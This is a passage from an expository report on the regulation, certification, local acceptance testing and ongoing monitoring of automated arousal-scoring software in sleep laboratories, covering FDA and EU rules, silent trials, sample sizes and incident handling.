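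A certificate for arousals is still useful. It shows that software has passed a test which its maker did not design, and a purchaser can ask a manufacturer why its product lacks one. Several questions remain:

- **Children and home recordings.** The program covers only adults and software for laboratory studies.
- **Unusual equipment.** The AASM describes the recordings as real-world data from several sites, but names neither the recorders nor the filters, so a laboratory can't check whether its own are among them.
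- **Later versions.** The certificate names version 8.3 and lasts three years, a long time for software of this kind. The public description doesn't explain what happens if EnsoData changes the arousal detector in 2027.
- **Patient outcomes.** The test measures agreement with technologists. It can't show whether patients get better diagnoses or treatment.

Innolitics lists no EnsoSleep clearance under code OLZ after 2021, so the public figures for its arousal detection are five years older than the certified version. They may no longer reflect how the software performs, and the AASM has published no replacement figures.

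### The AASM's position on artificial intelligence

In their updated position statement for the academy, *Artificial intelligence in sleep medicine*, Oks, Sachdeva and Davenport (2025) support responsible use of AI but stress the difficulty of clinical validation and the need to "ensure ongoing accuracy after implementation". The abstract names four areas that need attention: data privacy, fairness and transparency, infrastructure, and medical-legal questions.

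The demand for ongoing accuracy goes further than clearance or certification, which test a product at one point in time on patients from outside the clinic, and it makes the clinic partly responsible. However, the position states principles but sets no threshold for arousals, and neither it nor the certification page specifies how much of an automatically scored night a person at an accredited centre must check. A centre that wants to satisfy its accreditors should ask the AASM for the current standard in writing, because a certificate for the software does not show that the centre's own review is adequate.

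### European law

Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions belongs at least in class IIa under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021 and has no counterpart to the 510(k). It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health. In either class, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices. The manufacturer must also keep a clinical evaluation up to date and monitor the product after sale.

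Some older products are still on sale under the previous rules. They can remain on sale until the end of 2028 if they meet certain conditions, including that the manufacturer makes no significant change to their design or purpose. A clinic may therefore be using software that has not yet gone through the newer assessment.

European buyers also have less published information. The EU medical device regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so a hospital that wants performance figures for arousal detection in a sleep-scoring program usually has to ask the company.

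The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. Autoscoring software based on machine learning fits that description. Its makers will have to manage risks, use training and test data that represent the intended patients, keep technical records and logs, and design the product so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the Act, overseers must be able to recognise automation bias. Clinics also have duties, including assigning oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

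As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The original Act sets a start date of August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2, 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should check the amended text before planning around either date. Meanwhile, the Medical Device Regulation applies in full.

### Changing a cleared algorithm

A company that improves its arousal detector first has to decide whether it needs a new 510(k). US rules require one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The company makes this decision itself, with help from FDA guidance on software changes. Even when no submission is necessary, the manufacturer has to review, approve and document every design change, as stated in the letter to Honeynaps for SOMNUM 3.0.

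Fixing a typing error on the report screen needs no new clearance. Lowering the detection threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 changes only one number, but in the earlier example it raised the count from five to all nine possible arousals. Such a change directly affects clinical performance and would be hard to defend without a new submission.

Since the end of 2022, US law has also allowed a company to include a predetermined change control plan in its submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new 510(k). The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. A plan sets out the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits.

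For an arousal detector, a plan might allow retraining on recordings from a new amplifier. The company would commit in advance to a fixed set of test recordings from patients whose data it never uses for training. It might promise to release the new version only if precision and recall fall by no more than 2 percentage points and the average arousal index shifts by less than one per hour. If the retrained detector failed either condition, the old version would stay in use. The company could not use the plan to turn a program for diagnosing sleep disorders into one that predicts heart disease, because the intended use has to remain the same.

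The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes do not require a new assessment if the manufacturer specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

Sleep-scoring companies seem to have made little use of such plans so far, judging by a small sample of three products. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists no authorised plan for SomnoMetry, which the FDA cleared in 2022, and the FDA entry for the first version of DeepRESP has none either. 510k Database, an independent site that copies FDA records, lists none for Hypnos, a Cadwell program cleared in December 2025. Without a plan, a significant change to any of these products needs a new submission.

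Nox Medical took that route with DeepRESP. The FDA cleared the first version in March 2025 and the second eight months later. For the second version, the company updated the models for breathing and sleep stages, added automatic scoring of central apneas and lowered the minimum age. Both versions scored the same recordings, which makes this a better comparison than most. The second version's positive agreement was 45.6 percentage points higher for deep sleep (N3) and 0.8 points lower for arousals.

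The update can change a patient's arousal index even if the arousal marks stay the same, because the index also depends on hours of sleep. The new version recognised slightly less of the wake time than the old one, by 2.8 points, and mistook slightly less sleep for wakefulness. These changes are especially likely to shift the index in people who lie awake for much of the night. The summary gives no arousal index for either version.

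## Testing and monitoring a tool in one laboratory

A laboratory that buys a cleared and certified detector still doesn't know how it will perform on the laboratory's own equipment and patients, judged by its own scorers' standards. AASM's *Standards for Accreditation* (2026) require accredited US laboratories to have a credentialed scorer or a board-certified sleep specialist verify and edit computer-assisted scoring before anyone interprets the study. But the standards don't include a test for deciding whether to use the software.

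In 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published broader guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. They ask healthcare organisations to test AI tools on local data and keep checking them after installation, but leave the details to each organisation.

### An acceptance test

The closest published model for a local test is *Validation of the Somnolyzer 24×7 automatic scoring system in children* (Boira, Esteban and colleagues, 2025), a study from a Spanish hospital. Three sleep specialists scored recordings of 75 children without seeing each other's marks or the software's. The intraclass correlation coefficient for the arousal index was 0.68 to 0.94 between specialists and 0.69 to 0.92 between specialists and software. Differences in the respiratory disturbance index affected the diagnosis of three children when the researchers compared the specialists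 with one another, and of two when they compared the specialists with the software.

Another useful source is *Transformer models in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 review that recommends defining the users, the patients and the likely consequences of an error before choosing a model. A sleep laboratory could combine these sources into five steps, though some of the detail has to come from reasoning:

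| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the use and the worst credible errors | Published advice in *Transformer models in cardiovascular medicine* |
| 2. Collect consecutive local recordings, including poor ones | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI ask for local testing; "consecutive" is an inference |
| 3. Have at least two people score them without seeing the software's marks | Boira and colleagues did this; AASM requires blind scoring when laboratories compare technologists |
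| 4. Compare events, the arousal index and diagnoses | Partly published practice; using all three together is an inference |
| 5. Set acceptance limits before looking at the results | Inference; neither organisation gives limits for arousals |

Suppose the laboratory wants software to mark arousals in adults with suspected sleep apnea, and a technologist will correct the marks. Missed arousals could leave a sleepy patient with an AHI of 4.5 and no treatment. False arousals could put someone without symptoms in a higher severity category. The software could also misread a whole recording. Choo and colleagues describe a case, outside their main study, in which an export labelled values in volts as microvolts. The software did not detect the mistake, which a technologist would easily have caught.

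Testing the software on every patient in order stops the laboratory from choosing only clean recordings. Boira and colleagues left out recordings shorter than 6.5 hours, nights with less than 3 hours of sleep, and children whose main diagnosis was something other than apnea. Those exclusions suited their research question, but a clinic has to score such recordings too. If the software rejects a recording or crashes, the laboratory should count that as a result.

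The laboratory should keep the two scorers' marks separate, because the software's disagreement with them has to be judged against their disagreement with each other. It also needs to examine arousals separately from the AHI. In Singapore, the software's AHI agreed almost perfectly with the average of the two human scorings (ICC 0.96), but its counts of hypopneas (0.31) and arousals (0.46) agreed poorly. The high ICC for the AHI is partly due to the wide range of AHIs among the patients, from 0.3 to 134.

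A laboratory might write down limits like these before it opens the results:

| Measure | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Events | The software's F1 with each scorer is at most 0.05 below the scorers' F1 with each other |
| Arousal index | The average error is under 5 per hour in either direction, with its margin of error included |
| Diagnosis | The software changes no more severity categories than a second scorer does, and a physician examines every change |
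| Unusable recordings | The software gives a warning instead of a normal-looking report |

If the software fails to meet a limit, the maker may offer to adjust it. The laboratory then needs new recordings for the retest, because software tuned on the first set will do unusually well on that set. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI suggest asking about adjustments before buying.

### How many recordings are enough

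The average index error in a sample has a margin of error that depends on how much the error varies between patients and on the number of recordings:

margin = t × standard deviation / √n

Here t is a multiplier for 95% confidence, which is 2.01 for 50 recordings and 2.26 for 10. Ehrlich and colleagues found a standard deviation of 9.17 per hour in Dresden, which gives a margin of 2.01 × 9.17 / √50, or 2.6 per hour, for 50 recordings.

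The number of recordings also limits what the laboratory can say about rare, serious errors. Even if none occurs in the sample, some could occur later:

| Recordings | Margin for the average index error | Highest plausible rate of serious errors if the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±6.6 per hour | 26% |
| 50 | ±2.6 per hour | 6% |
| 200 | ±1.3 per hour | 1.5% |

With 50 recordings, the measured average error has to be below 2.4 per hour for the whole margin to stay within the example limit of 5. This is strict, but software with no systematic error would still pass about 94% of the time.

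Ten recordings from one patient group are far less informative. Suppose the software's index is 4 per hour too high on average in ten people with narcolepsy. The true average error could be from about 3 per hour too low to 11 too high. Such a small test can reveal a very large error, but it can't show that the software is safe for the group. Collecting ten recordings could also take a long time. Hypersomnia, which includes narcolepsy, accounted for 5% of Dresden's diagnostic nights. At that rate, 50 consecutive patients would include two or three with hypersomnia, and the laboratory would need about 200 patients to reach ten.

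If a laboratory cannot test the tool properly on a group of patients, it can keep scoring that group by hand or look for a study of the group elsewhere. *Validation of a deep learning-based system for sleep staging*, for example, describes a test of DeepRESP in people with atrial fibrillation, though the software used breathing belts instead of EEG to find arousals. Results from the laboratory's other patients are a poor substitute, because the errors in Dresden differed widely between diagnoses for some versions of the detector.

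Many tests are published without a reason for their sample size. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers software for eye images, found a sample-size calculation in only 22% of 131 studies. Choo and colleagues calculated their sample size to detect a 5-minute difference in scoring time, so the calculation did not address the accuracy of the arousal index.

### A silent trial and a staged start

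In a silent trial, software scores current patients' recordings, but doctors receive only the usual manual scores. This can reveal problems that testing on stored recordings does not. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends measuring missing data, delays, performance in subgroups and how often the model is applied to patients it was not built for. In a sleep laboratory, such patients might be children or people on breathing therapy.

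The setup in Singapore could fail at many points. The hospital's scoring computers had no internet access, so staff carried exported files to a separate machine on a thumb drive. The software on that machine had no screen interface, only a cube of lights that flashed during scoring, and staff then had to transfer the results back into the hospital's own viewing program. Choo and colleagues used the first five patients' recordings only to check the installation.

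*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 examples published between 2015 and 2025, but no formal guidelines for running such trials. Most of the studies reported technical measures such as precision and recall. Far fewer checked the software's output against what was clinically true for the patients. For arousals, that check requires scores from people who have not seen the software's results. Technologists can provide these during a silent trial with almost no extra work, if they score as usual and cannot open the results.

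The laboratory should decide in advance what it will do if the software finds something important. For example, a patient's manual AHI might be 4 and the software's 22. Each week, someone not involved in the patients' care could compare the manual and software scores and request a new manual score when they differ this much. Ignoring the difference to keep the trial silent could leave the patient undiagnosed.

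If the results meet the limits, live use can begin with one group, such as adults having a first diagnostic night, with a technologist reviewing the entire recording. Each further group would need its own evidence. *Transformer models in cardiovascular medicine* recommends limited live use with escalation rules set beforehand. A sleep laboratory might, for example, return to manual scoring if uncorrected arousal errors put two patients in the wrong severity category in a month.

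Reviews could later become shorter. Choo and colleagues propose checking arousals and apnea types thoroughly, scanning sleep stages quickly and not reviewing drops in oxygen. They expect this to take about 15 minutes instead of 32, but they did not test it.

### Monitoring

Even if a tool performs well at first, its performance can change. Penzel and Salanitro call for continuing evaluation at each site, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models. A monitoring plan for arousal detection therefore rests mostly on reasoning. Three measures are practical: repeated blind scoring of a random sample, the rate at which reviewers correct the software, and the distribution of the unedited arousal index.

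Accredited laboratories already do some blind scoring. Every quarter, each technologist scores 200 consecutive epochs in each of three recordings, and the laboratory compares the results, including arousals, with those of a sleep physician. Running the software on the same excerpts and comparing its unedited output would add very little work.

The AASM requires laboratories to measure the percentage of epochs on which two scorings agree, and each laboratory sets its own minimum. This percentage can be high even when the scorings disagree on most rare events, so the laboratory should also record precision and recall.

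Three recordings are also too few to track the index. If the error varied as much as it did in Dresden, the margin for the average error would be ±23 per hour for three full nights and ±5.8 for twelve over a year. Using four randomly chosen nights a month would reduce it to ±2.7 after a year.

The software produces an arousal index for every patient, so collecting the distribution takes no extra work. In Dresden, the average index was 27, with a standard deviation of 16. In a laboratory with similar patients and 60 studies a month, chance would usually move the monthly average by no more than 4. If an update raised every patient's index by a quarter, the average would rise by almost 7, enough to stand out in the first month. With ten studies a month, chance can move the average by 10, so the same change could go unnoticed.

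A shift in one measure doesn't identify the cause, but the three together can narrow it down:

| Change | Blind double scoring | Correction rate | Unedited arousal index |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sensors | Software agrees less with people; people may still agree with each other | Rises if reviewers notice the errors | Rises with more muscle activity in the EEG, falls if arousals look fainter |
| New manual version | People may disagree more while they learn the rule; software may follow the old one | Rises as reviewers apply the new rule | Stays the same until the software changes, while the final index shifts |
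| Software update | Software's agreement with people changes suddenly | Can rise or fall | May jump on the date of the update |

A new referral clinic could also shift the index by sending sicker patients. For brain scans, *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* similarly recommends that hospitals track changes in both equipment and patients.

### Why fewer corrections can be bad news

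A falling correction rate can mean that the software has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking carefully. Automation bias may grow when the software is right most of the time.

Take the earlier detector that made 44 false marks and missed 25 arousals in one night, 69 errors in all:

| | Errors by the software | Corrected | Left in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewers | 69 | 50 | 19 |
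| Same software, less attentive reviewers | 69 | 23 | 46 |
| Worse software, less attentive reviewers | 104 | 50 | 54 |

In the second row, corrections fall by more than half even though the software has not improved. In the third row, the correction rate is the same as at the start, but almost three times as many errors reach the physician.

To tell these cases apart, the laboratory needs scores from people who have not seen the software's marks. It can compare these scores with the unedited output to measure the software's accuracy, and with the reviewed output to measure the accuracy of the results patients receive. If the software's accuracy is steady but the reviewed scores get worse, the problem is the review. Reviewers should not know which nights are in the sample, since they would probably check those more carefully.

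### Versions, fallback and incidents

The laboratory can't test or monitor a tool properly without knowing which software scored each recording. For each study, it should store the software version, the detection threshold if staff can change it, the version of the scoring manual, the hypopnea rule, the unedited marks and the reviewer's name. Published research is a poor example to follow, since only 27% of the studies in the eye-imaging review reported the model version.

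Makers have their own duties when they change an algorithm, but the laboratory's contract should also require them to give notice before an update. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend clear channels for these notices, because an update may call for an unplanned performance check. Notice is especially important for cloud software, which can change without the laboratory installing anything.

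The most efficient check is to run the old and new versions on the same stored recordings, because differences between patients then cancel out. If the difference between the two versions' arousal indexes for the same person has a standard deviation of 3 per hour, 50 recordings are enough to estimate the average change to within about 0.9 per hour. The AASM requires laboratories to keep raw signals for at least five years, so the recordings should be available. The 50 recordings from the acceptance test are a good choice because they already have two human scorings.

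The laboratory also needs to be able to score by hand if an update fails or the software is unavailable. At the speeds measured in Singapore, this would take a laboratory with 750 patients a year about nine extra hours a week. If it has cut staff to match the time saved, it may not have anyone to do this. The laboratory could also keep the previous version of the software ready, if the maker still supports it.

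Suppose a technologist discovers in April that a March update has been marking muscle activity as arousals. The laboratory would stop using the new version, save the affected recordings with their unedited marks, and notify the maker. It would then list every patient whose recording was scored since the update and rescore their recordings, starting with patients whose severity category depended on an arousal. If rescoring changes a diagnosis, the treating doctor needs to know quickly, because the patient may already be on CPAP.

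Existing incident rules may not cover such an error. The AASM requires laboratories to analyse the causes of equipment and process failures and plan how to prevent them, but its examples of significant adverse events, such as deaths, injuries and assaults, do not include a wrong score. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI advise treating harm or a near miss involving AI, including a serious decline after an update, as a patient safety event. A hospital would log it internally and, where appropriate, send anonymised details to a patient safety organisation. For regulated devices, which include autoscoring software in the US, the two bodies also point to the FDA's reporting routes.

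### What to tell patients and referring doctors

The same guidance recommends telling patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care and explaining how it may use their data. It also recommends consent where relevant, but doesn't prescribe wording. For a sleep study, most people would need only a short explanation that software marked the sleep stages and events, a technologist checked them, and a doctor interpreted the results. If the laboratory sends recordings to the maker for tuning, it should explain that separately, because this use goes beyond the patient's own diagnosis.

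Referring doctors need more detail in the sleep report. The AASM already requires reports to state which option the laboratory used when the scoring manual allows several. Besides naming the software and the extent of the review, the laboratory could state how many similar patients it has tested the software on. A doctor treating someone with narcolepsy would then know if the laboratory had tested the software behind the arousal index on only two patients with that condition.

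### Small laboratories and shared test sets

Testing can take a small laboratory more time than the software saves. Manual scoring took an average of 70.7 minutes per recording in Singapore, so having two people score 50 nights by hand would take 118 hours. Reviewing the software's scoring instead of scoring manually saved 38.6 minutes per patient, so the laboratory would need 183 patients to recover that time. That would take three months at 750 patients a year and about 15 months at 150. Using the routine manual scores from a silent trial as one of the two scorings would halve the extra work.

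Monitoring is a greater burden than testing because it continues for as long as the tool is in use. Blind scoring of four nights by two people takes 9.4 hours a month. Automation saves the larger laboratory about 40 hours a month but the smaller one only 8, so the smaller one would lose time overall. Marking only arousals in the monthly sample would reduce the work to roughly 4 hours at the speeds measured in The Hague, but the laboratory would learn less about changes in diagnosis.

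Some managers may already doubt that the software is worth the trouble. In a survey Roy describes in *Autoscoring software developers prove it*, 30% of sleep laboratory supervisors saw no significant positives in autoscoring. Laboratories also face obstacles besides time. According to *The silent trial*, a successful trial needs enough patients, AI expertise, data storage and a clinician who can secure funding, and few small laboratories have all four.

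A tool's maker could take over some of the monitoring, as the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI allow. But the maker has an interest in the result, so the laboratory should at least choose the recordings and keep the blind scores itself.

Shared test sets are a better way to spread the cost. The AASM's certification test is far larger than one small laboratory could afford. For its earlier staging pilot, the AASM had 11 scorers mark over 100 recordings from many institutions. Laboratories could also pool recordings from patients with rare disorders. Five laboratories with ten narcolepsy recordings each would have 50 in total, reducing the margin of error from 6.6 to about 2.6 per hour. The margin would be somewhat larger if the software performs differently at each site.

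A shared set can't show whether a laboratory's amplifier produces unfamiliar signals or whether its technologists mark more arousals than the reference panel. Scoring habits made a large difference in Singapore, where the software agreed much better with an outside company's scoring than with that of the hospital's technologists. A small laboratory could examine its scoring habits by having its technologists score some of the shared recordings and comparing their marks with the panel's. It could then use its limited time to check local signals and patients who are difficult to score, and rely on the shared set for the detector's general accuracy. To rely on the shared set, it needs the actual results for each software version and patient group, which the AASM does not publish.
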